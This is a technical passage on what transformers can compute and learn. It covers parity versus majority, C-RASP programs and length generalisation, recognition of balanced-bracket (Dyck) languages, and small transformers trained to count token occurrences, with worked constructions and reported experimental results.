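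Training does not produce this solution. Chiang and Cholak's trained models failed on PARITY, as had those in earlier work. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples drawn from the 256 possible 8-bit strings. Across five runs, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

A failure to fit the training data suggests a problem with learning. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation based on a task's average sensitivity, which is the expected number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped. For PARITY on strings of L bits, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is L. For MAJORITY, flipping one bit can change the answer only when the string is within one bit of a tie, and the average sensitivity is about 0.8√L. At 101 bits, the average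 sensitivity is 101 for PARITY and about 8 for MAJORITY.

Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer's output is very sensitive to the input, it is also very sensitive to the weights. The weights that solve PARITY are therefore isolated points, so a small change to them breaks the solution, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

Altabaa and colleagues' results for MAJORITY fit this account. The small transformers they trained learned the task, and those trained on at most 32 bits still worked on 256. None of the five large pretrained language models they tested solved MAJORITY at 128 bits with step-by-step reasoning turned off, although some succeeded on short strings. The architecture itself does not explain this failure, since the small models succeeded.

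### What gradient descent finds on majority

The hand-built solution proves only that suitable weights exist. The weights that training produces are easier to study in a model small enough to analyse completely, such as a transformer with one head, an embedding dimension of 1, and no positional encoding, MLP, layer normalisation or residual connection. This model averages the head's outputs over all positions and passes the result to a linear classifier. Its attention scores take only two values, one for pairs of equal bits and one for pairs of different bits. In the hand-built solution, the two scores are the same.

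Ten such models, trained with the optimiser Adam on strings of 11 bits, all reached 100% accuracy on strings of 301 bits. None used uniform attention. Pairs of equal bits had a score of about 0.55 and pairs of different bits about −0.55, a gap of 1.10. Each position therefore gave a bit equal to its own about three times as much weight as a different bit.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let p be the proportion of ones and q the proportion of zeros, let the values be +1 and −1, and let r be the ratio of the two weights. The average over all positions is then

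(p − q) × (r + pq(r² − 1)) / (r + pq(r − 1)²).

The fraction is positive whenever r is at least 1, so the sign is that of p − q, as the task requires. With uniform attention, r = 1 and the fraction is 1. Near a tie, where pq is close to 1/4, the fraction becomes (r² + 4r − 1)/(r + 1)², which peaks at 1.25 when r = 3. The corresponding gap in scores is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the value found in training. The trained models may therefore use the attention pattern that best separates near-ties. However, the gain over uniform attention is only 25%, and the margin still shrinks as 1/L.

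These models still use uniform averaging in the last step before the classifier. This average would recover the majority even if every position attended only to copies of its own bit. In a model that reads its answer from one position, the attention head would have to do the averaging.

The result also depended on the optimiser. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the same model performed at chance. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, small models succeeded, but six of ten runs failed at an embedding dimension of 1,024. With saturated attention during training, only five of ten runs succeeded, though about nine in ten did with more training data. Even then, the successful models put more attention on equal bits instead of spreading it uniformly.

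The training data mattered as well. Strings of even length can be ties, which the experiment labelled as "no majority".

| Training strings | Ties | Class balance | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length | None | 50/50 | 95.5% |
| Even length | About 22% | About 61/39 | 70.9% |
| Even length, no ties | None | 50/50 | 95.8% |
| Even length, more ties | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% |
| Even length, no ties, unequal classes | None | 35/65 | 95.8% |

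The ties caused the drop, since unequal classes alone made no difference. One possible reason is that a tied string does not push the model towards preferring equal bits. The classifier's threshold may also contribute. At length 12, any threshold between 6/12 and 7/12 separates ties from majorities. The midpoint, about 0.54, classifies every string of that length correctly but wrongly rejects a 300-bit string with 160 ones.

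### C-RASP: programs that can only count

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*, extends the majority test to a whole programming language. A program is a list of definitions, each of which gives every position i either a truth value or a count. The only operation that moves information between positions is

C(i) := #[j ≤ i] P(j),

which counts the positions up to and including i where the condition P holds. All other operations work at a single position. They test which token is there, combine truth values with "and" and "not", add or subtract counts, and compare one count with another. The program accepts a string if its last definition is true at the last position.

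MAJORITY takes three lines. The table gives their values at each position of "0 1 1 0 1".

| Definition | Values |
|---|---|
| Ones(i) := #[j ≤ i] (token j is 1) | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Zeros(i) := #[j ≤ i] (token j is 0) | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Majority(i) := not (Ones(i) ≤ Zeros(i)) | no, no, yes, no, yes |

Each count compiles to a head with uniform attention and a causal mask. The head returns the count divided by t, the number of visible tokens including BOS. An MLP can then compare the two fractions.

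A later line can count the positions where the comparison holds only if the result is a clear yes or no at every position. The BOS weight, 1/t, makes this possible because two different counts differ by at least 1, so their fractions differ by at least 1/t. An MLP can therefore convert every comparison into exactly +1/t or −1/t, which layer normalisation scales to +1 or −1. The compiled transformer needs about two residual-stream dimensions per program variable, according to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026).

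The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another. MAJORITY has depth 1. To check that some "a" comes before some "b", which comes before some "c", a program can count the a's, then the b's with an "a" before them, then the c's with such a "b" before them. This program has depth 3.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that C-RASP programs of depth k recognise exactly the same languages as k-layer transformers with a BOS token and no positional encoding. These transformers round every number to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. The paper also proved that each additional layer lets them recognise more languages.

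Their examples are strings of alternating blocks, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. A model with k layers should be able to recognise strings with exactly k + 2 blocks, but not k + 3. Trained transformers without positional encodings followed this prediction closely for four to eleven blocks. Models with the predicted number of layers had an accuracy of 95% to 100%, while models with one layer fewer had between 22% and 77%. For twelve blocks, models with the predicted ten layers reached only 62%, against 27% for models with nine.

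### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

C-RASP has become important mainly because it predicts when a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers generalise in this way on every task with a C-RASP program, assuming an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes this learner as seeing the inputs up to some length and picking a transformer that fits them perfectly, with a preference for simple ones. Once the training length is large enough, the chosen transformer also works on longer inputs. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent behaves like this learner.

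The experiments in the same paper agreed with the theory. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, but not on the other tasks tested, including PARITY. Some of the programs used an extension of C-RASP that includes positional information. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, point out that all these tasks are in TC⁰ and that transformers can in principle express them. Knowing what a transformer can express would therefore not have been enough to predict the failures.

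For some tasks, it is hard to tell whether a C-RASP program exists. For example, the set of strings made of the chunks "ab" and "bbaa" looks like the set made of "ab" and "aabb", and a machine with a few states can recognise either one, but only the first set has a C-RASP program.

To see why, treat each "a" as a step up and each "b" as a step down. In the first set, a step from 0 down to −1 always leads to −2, so at every point the counts of these two downward steps must be equal or differ by one. A program can check this by counting. In the second set, a step from 0 up to 1 may or may not lead to 2. To reject "aababb", a model must determine whether the path has already reached 2 since it was last at 0. If several "ab" chunks come first, the total counts are not enough to determine this.

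Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that answers the question for every regular language (one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise). It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of how strings change the machine's state.

They tested the predictions on 125 regular languages. They trained transformers without positional encodings to track the machine's state on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training length for languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after it for the rest. However, they chose model sizes by accuracy on the longest strings and reported the best of up to five successful runs. The results therefore show that training can find a solution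 that works on longer strings, but not how often it does.

### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for C-RASP leaves open how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute this length in general. A learner that knows an upper limit on the size of the right program needs strings long enough to distinguish any two programs within that limit that accept different strings. If this length were computable, an algorithm could decide whether two programs accept the same strings by trying every string up to that length, but that problem is undecidable.

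No such method can exist, because C-RASP programs can encode equations. The counts of different symbols in a string stand for the unknowns, and the program checks whether those counts satisfy equations such as x · y = z. The program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve it. The result applies to programs of depth 2 and above, and so to transformers with two or more layers.

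This applies to the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. Earlier work had found computable bounds for depth 1. For MAJORITY, it is enough to see strings whose length is quadratic in the largest constant the program may contain. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also found an exponential bound for programs that never subtract one count from another. Such programs correspond to transformers with fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. MAJORITY falls outside this class because it compares two counts that can both grow without limit.

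The size of the program matters even when a bound exists. One version of PARITY accepts a string if its number of a's is even and at most 2k. A C-RASP program can recognize these strings by listing the allowed counts, which are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. Yet transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs on this task, even at moderate values such as k = 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the length of the list, which grows in proportion to k. They proved that, for programs of this type, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size. A test for more than k a's needs only the digits of k, so its program size grows as log k, and the number of examples it needs is at most polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer inputs on the threshold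 test but failed on the bounded parity test. The bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that the parity test needs exponentially many examples.

A transformer allowed to write intermediate steps can also turn parity into a comparison of counts. In a program by Kraus and colleagues, the model alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For "1101", which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. But transformers that Kraus and colleagues trained on written-out reasoning for parity failed on longer inputs. They did better when the text included tokens that marked positions.

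### What uniform attention cannot do cheaply

In C-RASP, every head averages over all earlier positions, whatever the current token is. Ordinary attention can instead select positions whose keys match the query. Altabaa and colleagues used a lookup task to measure how much this restriction limits C-RASP. The input lists 2^m keys of m bits each, each with a value of +1 or −1. It ends with one of the keys, and the model has to return that key's value.

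An ordinary softmax head can solve the task with a residual stream of only m + 2 dimensions. The score between the query and a key falls with each bit that differs between them. With suitable weights, the matching key gets at least 40% of the attention and all the other keys together get less than 20%, so the sign of the output is correct.

With uniform attention, the averages over the list are the same for every query, so together they must determine all 2^m values. There are 2^(2^m) possible lists of values, while a single count over 2^m items has only 2^m + 1 possible results. A C-RASP program therefore needs at least 2^m / log₂(2^m + 1) counts. For m = 10, that is at least 103 counts, compared with a width of 12 for the softmax head. Altabaa and colleagues proved a similar exponential bound on the width of any transformer that uses only uniform attention, for a fixed number of layers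 and fixed precision.

This does not contradict the exact match between C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers. The proof replaces a query-dependent head with a separate count for every possible query vector, and the number of these vectors grows exponentially with the width.

In training, softmax models reached 100% accuracy for every m from 2 to 6. Models with uniform attention did well at m = 2 but fell to about 55% at m = 6, where guessing gives 50%. The lookup at m = 6 needs at most 64 counts, which should fit in the larger uniform-attention models, which had four layers and 256 dimensions. Their failure therefore probably reflects difficulty in learning as well as the limits of uniform attention.

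Despite this restriction, C-RASP correctly predicted whether transformers would succeed on inputs longer than those in training in 13 of Altabaa and colleagues' 16 task settings, more than any of the other six theories they compared. Two of the three errors concerned brackets nested to a limited depth, where a C-RASP program exists but the trained models did not generalize to longer strings. The third was a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. No C-RASP program can do this, but transformers trained on short inputs learned it and still succeeded on inputs up to eight times as long.

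## Recognising balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket and no bracket is left open. For example, "(())" is balanced but "())(" is not. To check a string, one can keep a running balance that rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the balance never drops below zero and ends at zero. Uniform attention is well suited to computing this balance because it is the difference between two counts.

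Most research on the subject uses one of these languages:

- Dyck-1 contains the balanced strings with a single kind of bracket.
- Shuffle-Dyck has several kinds of bracket, and each kind must balance when the others are ignored. It includes "({)}".
- Dyck-k has k kinds of bracket, which must also nest correctly, so each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. Dyck-2 includes "({})" but not "({)}".

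Dyck-k interests theorists because it captures nesting in general. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that simple operations can turn Dyck-k languages into any context-free language, the class that describes nested phrases and most program syntax.

Weiss and colleagues require an output at every position. The model outputs T if the string so far is balanced, P if more brackets could still balance it, and F if nothing can.

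### Dyck-1 with two averages

Let opening brackets have value +1 and closing brackets −1. A head with uniform attention and a causal mask then outputs, at position i,

(opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far) / i.

This fraction has the same sign as the balance, so the model doesn't need to recover a count. The first MLP sets a flag wherever the fraction is negative. In the second layer, another uniform head averages the flags up to the current position. If that average is above zero, the answer is F. Otherwise, the answer is T if the first fraction is zero and P if it is positive.

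The table traces this method on "(()))(".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| First head | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/5 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Output | P | P | P | T | F | F |

The first head outputs 0 both at position 4, where the prefix "(())" is balanced, and at position 6, where no further brackets can balance the prefix "(()))(". Only the second head distinguishes the two cases.

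The RASP program for Dyck-1 multiplies the fractions by the position to get actual counts, then compares the counts. The signs are the same without the multiplication, and the RASP program for Shuffle-Dyck leaves it out.

Both averages become harder to read as the string grows. The balance is always even at an even position i, so the nonzero fractions closest to zero are +2/i and −2/i. A single early violation contributes only 1/i to the second head's output. These margins shrink as they do in the majority test, and layer normalisation can again amplify them.

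Dyck-1 also has a short C-RASP program, from which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues derive a bound on the training data needed. For a transformer with L layers and width d, the number of examples needed for an error rate below ε grows at most in proportion to Ld/ε. Their example needs at least seven layers, one for each of the program's operations, although two layers of averaging are enough to recognise Dyck-1. The bound also applies to an unusual learner, which draws random weights until a set fits every training example, so it gives little indication of how quickly gradient descent would learn the task.

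### Shuffle-Dyck keeps one balance per kind

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) extends the averaging method to several kinds of bracket. Each kind gets two coordinates of the embedding, which are +1 and −1 for its opening bracket, −1 and +1 for its closing bracket, and 0 for all other brackets. The key matrix is zero, so attention is uniform, and one head computes every balance at once. The MLP then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first coordinate of a pair is positive if that kind has more opening than closing brackets so far, and the second is positive if it has fewer. A string belongs to the language if no second coordinate is ever positive and all coordinates are zero at the end. An additional layer can check both conditions.

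In "({)}", for example, the balance of the round brackets runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and that of the curly brackets 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither goes negative and both end at zero. The whole test for two kinds of bracket takes two layers and three heads when written in RASP.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict every bracket that could legally come next. The training strings were all valid, so the model never had to keep track of an earlier violation. An opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever the balance for its kind is positive. More than one kind of closing bracket can therefore be legal at once, unlike in Dyck-k, as *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) also points out.

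A single layer should be enough for this version of the task, and models with one layer and one head did generalise well. The best results came from models with a causal mask and no positional encoding. After training on strings of up to 50 brackets of two kinds, they reached 100% accuracy on lengths 51 to 100 and 93.0% on lengths 101 to 150. A string counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position. On the same two ranges, models with absolute position encodings reached 85.2% and 63.3%, and those with relative encodings reached 51.6% and 3.8%.

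The trained model also resembled the construction internally. Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the smallest model that generalised well and found that its attention was uniform. The value vectors of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. For each of the two kinds of bracket, a different coordinate of the head's output had a correlation of about 0.99 with that kind's balance divided by length. They didn't intervene on these values to test whether the predictions depended on them, but it is hard to see what else the model could have used.

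A plain average can fail when the task changes slightly. In one variant of Dyck-1, a reset symbol cancels everything before it. One-layer models without positional encodings got only 45.1% of strings right even at the training lengths. They failed because the reset symbol's value and attention weight could not depend on the brackets it had to cancel. Two-layer models reached 100% at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings.

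Another variant limits how deeply brackets may nest. At the maximum depth, the model has to rule out another opening bracket. It can't do this without a BOS token or positional encoding, because every position in a run of opening brackets has the same average. Positional encodings made the task possible in principle but helped little in practice. With a maximum depth of 2, accuracy was 74.6% at the training lengths and 3.1% on longer strings. A BOS token adds one fixed item to the average, so the average changes with the number of opening brackets, as in the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted.

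### Matching brackets in Dyck-k

Tracking a separate balance for each bracket type is not enough alone to recognise Dyck-k. In the string "{()(})", every balance stays non-negative and ends at zero, yet the brackets cross. To detect this, a model has to find the opening bracket that each closing bracket would match and check that the two are the same type.

The RASP program of Weiss and colleagues first computes the depth at every position, which is the balance counted over all kinds of bracket. It uses the depth just after an opening bracket and just before a closing one, so both members of a pair have the same depth. For each bracket, it then uses `selector_width` to count the brackets at the same depth, up to and including that bracket. Opening and closing brackets alternate at each depth, so a closing bracket's partner is the bracket at the same depth whose count is one lower.

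| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | { | ( | ) | ( | } | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Number at that depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Partner's position | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Kinds agree | – | – | yes | – | no | no |
| Output | P | P | P | P | F | F |

The "}" at position 5 is the fourth bracket at depth 2, so its partner is the third, which is a "(". These are different kinds of bracket, so the output is F from position 5 on. A final uniform head carries the error forward, as in Dyck-1.

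Fractions are no longer enough, because a depth of 1 appears as 1/3 at position 3 and as 1/9 at position 9. A head that looks for equal depths must first undo this division by position. The program also needs exact counts to pick out the bracket whose number is one lower, so it has the same precision problems as the BOS calculation.

The program uses four layers with at most two heads each, however many kinds of bracket there are, although RASP doesn't specify how wide the embeddings must be. Weiss and colleagues describe it as the first demonstration that transformers can fully recognise Dyck-k for all k. They also give a version with one layer fewer, which looks for the latest opening bracket at the same depth and so doesn't need to number the brackets. However, this version requires an operation that RASP lacks, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. Softmax attention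 can do this by scoring later positions higher, but the head then puts its weight on one bracket and is no longer uniform.

A one-layer transformer cannot recognise Dyck-2 at any practical width. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that the width must grow in proportion to the input length, even if brackets never nest more than two deep. In the proof, two people each hold part of a string of length N and must exchange at least N − 1 bits to decide whether the whole string is balanced. A one-layer model would have to fit that much information into its attention output.

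### Hard attention and limited depth

Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* proves that no transformer with hard attention can recognise PARITY or Dyck-2. The bracket result holds even for a single kind of bracket. The RASP programs don't contradict this, because their heads average over many positions.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that hard attention does work if the nesting depth has a fixed limit D. They consider this restriction realistic for natural language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep. Their first network has D + 1 layers and does not count. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and adjacent partners cancel. In "(()())", the two inner pairs cancel in the first layer and the outer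 pair in the second. The final layer checks for leftover brackets and pairs of different kinds. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) works through the version for one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of 2, in which a single bit per position records whether that bracket is still unmatched.

Their second network has only two layers and does begin with a count. A uniform head in the first layer computes the depth d divided by the position i. The MLP and layer normalisation turn this into a vector of length 1 at the angle

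θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

The angle depends on the ratio of d to D + 2 − d. Dividing both by the unknown length i leaves the ratio unchanged, so the angle does not depend on i. Two positions at the same depth get identical vectors, with a dot product of 1. At different depths, the dot product is below 1 − 1/(10D²).

In the second layer, position i gives position j the score

20D² × (dot product of their depth vectors) + j/n + 2 (if j is an opening bracket),

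where n is the length of the string. A difference in depth costs more than 2 points. That outweighs the j/n term, which never exceeds 1, so the highest score goes to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. This is the innermost bracket still open, and its kind determines which closing bracket may come next. After "({}", for instance, the depth is 1, the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", and the only legal closing bracket is ")".

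Both networks need numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Yao and colleagues also proved that no hard-attention network can recognise balanced brackets with slower growth, even at a maximum nesting depth of 2. They say that the two-layer network could handle unlimited nesting depth if it also received the input length, but they doubt that training would find such a solution.

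### What trained models achieve

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes predicted by their programs on strings of up to 100 tokens. With one head per layer, the best models reached 99.67% accuracy on Dyck-1 with two layers and 99.85% on Dyck-2 with three. The Dyck-2 size comes from the shorter program, which uses the additional operation. Neither model's attention fully matched its program.

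The accuracy of smaller models suggests that these sizes are not strictly necessary for a good score:

| Task | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, doubled width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

These are averages over training runs. The high score of the one-layer models on Dyck-1 doesn't refute the argument for a second layer. A model that reads only the current balance makes mistakes only at positions where the balance went negative earlier and then recovered, and these may be fairly rare in the data.

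Yao and colleagues trained two-layer models on languages with 2 to 128 kinds of bracket and maximum depths of 3 to 15, then tested them on longer strings as well, scoring only the predictions of closing brackets. Accuracy was above 99.9% at the training lengths and above 94% on longer strings. Performance on longer strings depended heavily on the position encoding. On a language with eight kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, models trained on strings of up to 700 tokens kept near-perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,400 only when the encoding was a single number proportional to the position. Models with learned encodings or sine and cosine encodings did well at the training lengths but failed to generalise to longer strings.

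### What the BOS token does for brackets

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, measured the effect of a BOS token. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict the legal next brackets on strings of up to 50 brackets, and counted a test string as correct only if every prediction in it was correct.

| Language | Length 76–100, no BOS | Length 76–100, BOS | Length 102–126, no BOS | Length 102–126, BOS |
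|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Dyck-2 | 14.5% | 93.3% | 0.006% | 58.8% |
| Dyck-3 | 32.6% | 93.2% | 5.5% | 66.9% |
| Dyck-4 | 42.9% | 93.8% | 9.1% | 72.4% |

The BOS token makes little difference for Dyck-1, as one would expect if the sign of an average is enough, but a large difference for the other languages. It did not help LSTMs, older networks that read a string one token at a time and can update a counter as they go.

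Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the gain by what the second layer attends to. In the models with BOS, one head typically put nearly all its weight on the innermost open bracket, or on the BOS token when no bracket was open. The BOS token marked the bottom of a stack, the list of open brackets a conventional program would keep. This pattern held perfectly at the training lengths. The models without BOS almost never showed it on Dyck-2, even at lengths where they were almost perfectly accurate, so they must have solved those strings in another way.

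The token may also have helped the models count, as Weiss and colleagues suggest. The accuracy figures are compatible with both uses. The second-layer attention maps support the stack explanation, but they don't show how the first layer computed depth, the step where the token would matter for counting.

### Why attention maps can mislead

Two-layer transformers trained in the standard way on brackets of limited depth usually learn attention patterns other than the stack pattern, many of which look nothing like a stack. Some of these models still predict accurately, because the task has many solutions, including some with uniform attention in the second layer.

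If the first layer has computed the depth of every bracket, the second can keep a separate balance for each combination of kind and depth, again by averaging values of +1 and −1. In "{()}(", the curly brackets at depth 1 cancel, as do the round brackets at depth 2. The only nonzero balance is 1/5, for round brackets at depth 1, so the next closing bracket must be ")". A map of this head's attention would be flat and would not show that the model tracks nesting, because all the relevant information is in the values.

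In general, the two brackets of a matched pair should cancel in the head's output, because inserting a complete pair never changes which closing bracket may come next. Uniform attention easily meets this requirement, as do many uneven patterns. Trained models tended to generalise better the closer their attention came to this balance, and penalising imbalance during training improved accuracy on longer strings. A model can therefore solve the task without a stack-like attention map, and having such a map does not indicate how well the model will generalise.

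### Inside a trained bracket classifier

Researchers have analysed a small transformer in more detail. It classifies whole strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. It has three layers with two heads each and no causal mask, and its output comes from the position of a begin token.

One head in the first layer computes the balance by averaging. From an opening bracket, it attends roughly evenly to that bracket and everything to its right. Opening and closing brackets contribute vectors that point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995, so the head's output encodes the proportion of opening brackets from the current position to the end. The model in effect scans the string from right to left, using proportions throughout.

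The rest of the network runs two tests on these proportions:

1. At the first bracket, the average covers the whole string, and the proportion must be exactly one half. Two later heads carry the result to the begin token. They also respond to whether the string starts with an opening bracket.
2. At every position, the proportion must be at most one half, because a higher value means that some opening bracket to the right never closes. A head in the last layer looks for positions that fail.

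These are the two conditions for Dyck-1, checked from right to left. The model collects the answer at the begin token, but the analysis gives no evidence that it uses the attention weight on that token to count.

The attention is only approximately uniform. The head also gives some weight to brackets to the left of the current position, and a proportion adjusted for this explained the second test better than the ideal proportion did.

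The analysis tested the explanation by replacing internal values with values from other strings that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if two strings both pass the first test, swapping the outputs of the heads that carry the result should not lower performance. The score runs from 0%, for shuffled answers, to 100%, for the intact model. The account of the three later heads scored 93%. Adding the claim that the first two get their information from the averaging head lowered the score to 88%, compared with 84% when that head's output came from a random string. The averaging head therefore matters for this test, but the margin is small.

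Combining the detailed claims about both tests lowered the score to 72%, which corresponds to a prediction loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only about 0.57. The replacements often made the network assign high probability to the wrong answer, so the explanation misses details that the model depends on, even though the averaging head and the two tests are visible in its weights and outputs.

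## Small transformers trained to count repeated tokens

The histogram task is to count how often each token occurs in a sequence. In the last step of the RASP program for this task, an MLP of unspecified size converts attention weight to a count. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained transformers of many sizes on the task to find out what attention and the MLP each contribute.

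Small transformers can count repeated tokens using two strategies. In relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with every token in the sequence, and the attention weights reflect the number of matches. In inventory-based counting, attention averages the sequence into one vector of frequencies, and the MLP reads the entry for the current token. Relation-based counting can work with a single hidden neuron in the MLP, while inventory-based counting needs one for every token in the alphabet.

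### The models

The alphabet has T = 32 tokens, and every sequence has L = 10 tokens. The models have one layer and no causal mask. The embedding size d and the MLP width p each range from 1 to 128. At each position, the model scores every possible count and outputs the one with the highest score.

The models also differ in how they mix information between positions. Some use fixed mixing, where the weights depend only on the positions. Others use dot products between tokens, as ordinary attention does. Some versions apply softmax to the weights, and some add a BOS token.

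### Why softmax hides the count

Suppose each token has its own one-hot vector, so its dot product is 1 with a copy of itself and 0 with any other token. Without softmax, the head adds up the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its dot product with the current token. If the current token occurs k times, the sum is k times its vector. A neuron that sums the coordinates then outputs k, whichever token it is.

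Softmax turns this sum into an average. The coordinates of each one-hot vector add up to 1, so the coordinates of their average do too. The direction that carried the count is therefore constant, and the same neuron reads 1 for every count.

Some information about the count remains. If identical tokens score 1 and all others score 0, a token that occurs once among ten receives 23% of the attention, while one that occurs three times receives 54% across its copies. But this share is stored in the token's own coordinate, such as the "a" coordinate for an "a", and a neuron has fixed weights, so it can't read a different coordinate for each token. Sharpening the softmax removes this information too, because the head then averages only identical copies.

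### One neuron and a BOS token

The BOS token restores a direction that all tokens share. In Behrens and colleagues' construction, its vector has a 1 in all 32 coordinates. Its dot product with any token is therefore 1, the same as for a match. For a token that occurs k times, the BOS weight is

a = e / ((k + 1)e + L − k).

This is the earlier formula for the BOS weight with phantom matches, for s = 1. The coordinates of the BOS vector add up to 32 and those of every other token add up to 1. The neuron that sums the coordinates of the head's output therefore reads

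32a + (1 − a) = 31a + 1,

or a(T − 1) + 1 for an alphabet of any size. The residual stream also adds the current token's own vector, which contributes another 1 whatever the token is, and the neuron's bias can cancel it.

The neuron's value, h, falls as the count rises, but it does not fall in equal steps. The output layer can still pick the right count with scores that are linear in h. If h_c is the value that belongs to count c, one suitable score is

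score for c = 2h_c × h − h_c².

This equals h² − (h − h_c)², so the count whose value is closest to h always gets the highest score. For example, the score for a count of 3 is 11.43h − 32.66. The table shows the result for three counts.

| True count k | BOS weight a | Neuron h | Score for 1 | Score for 3 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 6.84 | **46.75** | 45.49 | 43.20 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 5.71 | 31.40 | **32.66** | 32.08 |
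| 5 | 0.128 | 4.95 | 21.00 | 23.97 | **24.55** |

The output layer stores one pair of numbers for each count instead of computing 1/a, which is practical for ten possible counts. Here too, the values of h for neighbouring counts get closer together as the count grows. h drops by 0.62 between counts of 1 and 2, but only by 0.17 between 9 and 10.

The construction also depends on the fixed length. Matches score only 1 more than other tokens, so the phantom matches are large, but with L = 10 the number of non-matching tokens is always 10 − k and the output layer can correct for them. In a sequence of 15 tokens, a token that occurs three times would give h = 4.68. The closest value in the model trained for length 10 is 4.66, which corresponds to a count of 6.

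### One neuron per token

Inventory-based counting works without a BOS token. Uniform attention averages the one-hot vectors into a list of frequencies. For "a b a a", these are 3/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The residual stream adds the current token's vector, raising that token's coordinate by 1. At the "b", the coordinates are therefore 3/4 for "a" and 5/4 for "b".

The MLP needs a neuron for each token in the alphabet. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its coordinate and replaces a negative result with zero, which leaves only the current token's frequency. If the current token is "b", for example, the neuron for "a" gives 0 and the neuron for "b" gives 1/4. The sequence always has the same length, so the output layer can map each frequency to a count.

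The table gives the MLP width that these constructions need when d is at least 32.

| Mixing | Strategy | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Inventory-based | 32 |
| Dot products | Relation-based | 1 |
| Dot products and softmax | Inventory-based | 32 |
| Dot products, softmax and BOS | Relation-based | 1 |

In the third row, the head can attend uniformly because comparing tokens gives no advantage. Adding one symbol to the input therefore reduces the number of hidden neurons needed by 31.

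### What the trained models learned

The strategy the models learned depended on their architecture. Behrens and colleagues examined one model with softmax and a BOS token that reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention weight on BOS fell as the current token became more frequent. When they bypassed the attention layer and fed the MLP mixtures with different shares of BOS, the predicted count changed with the share.

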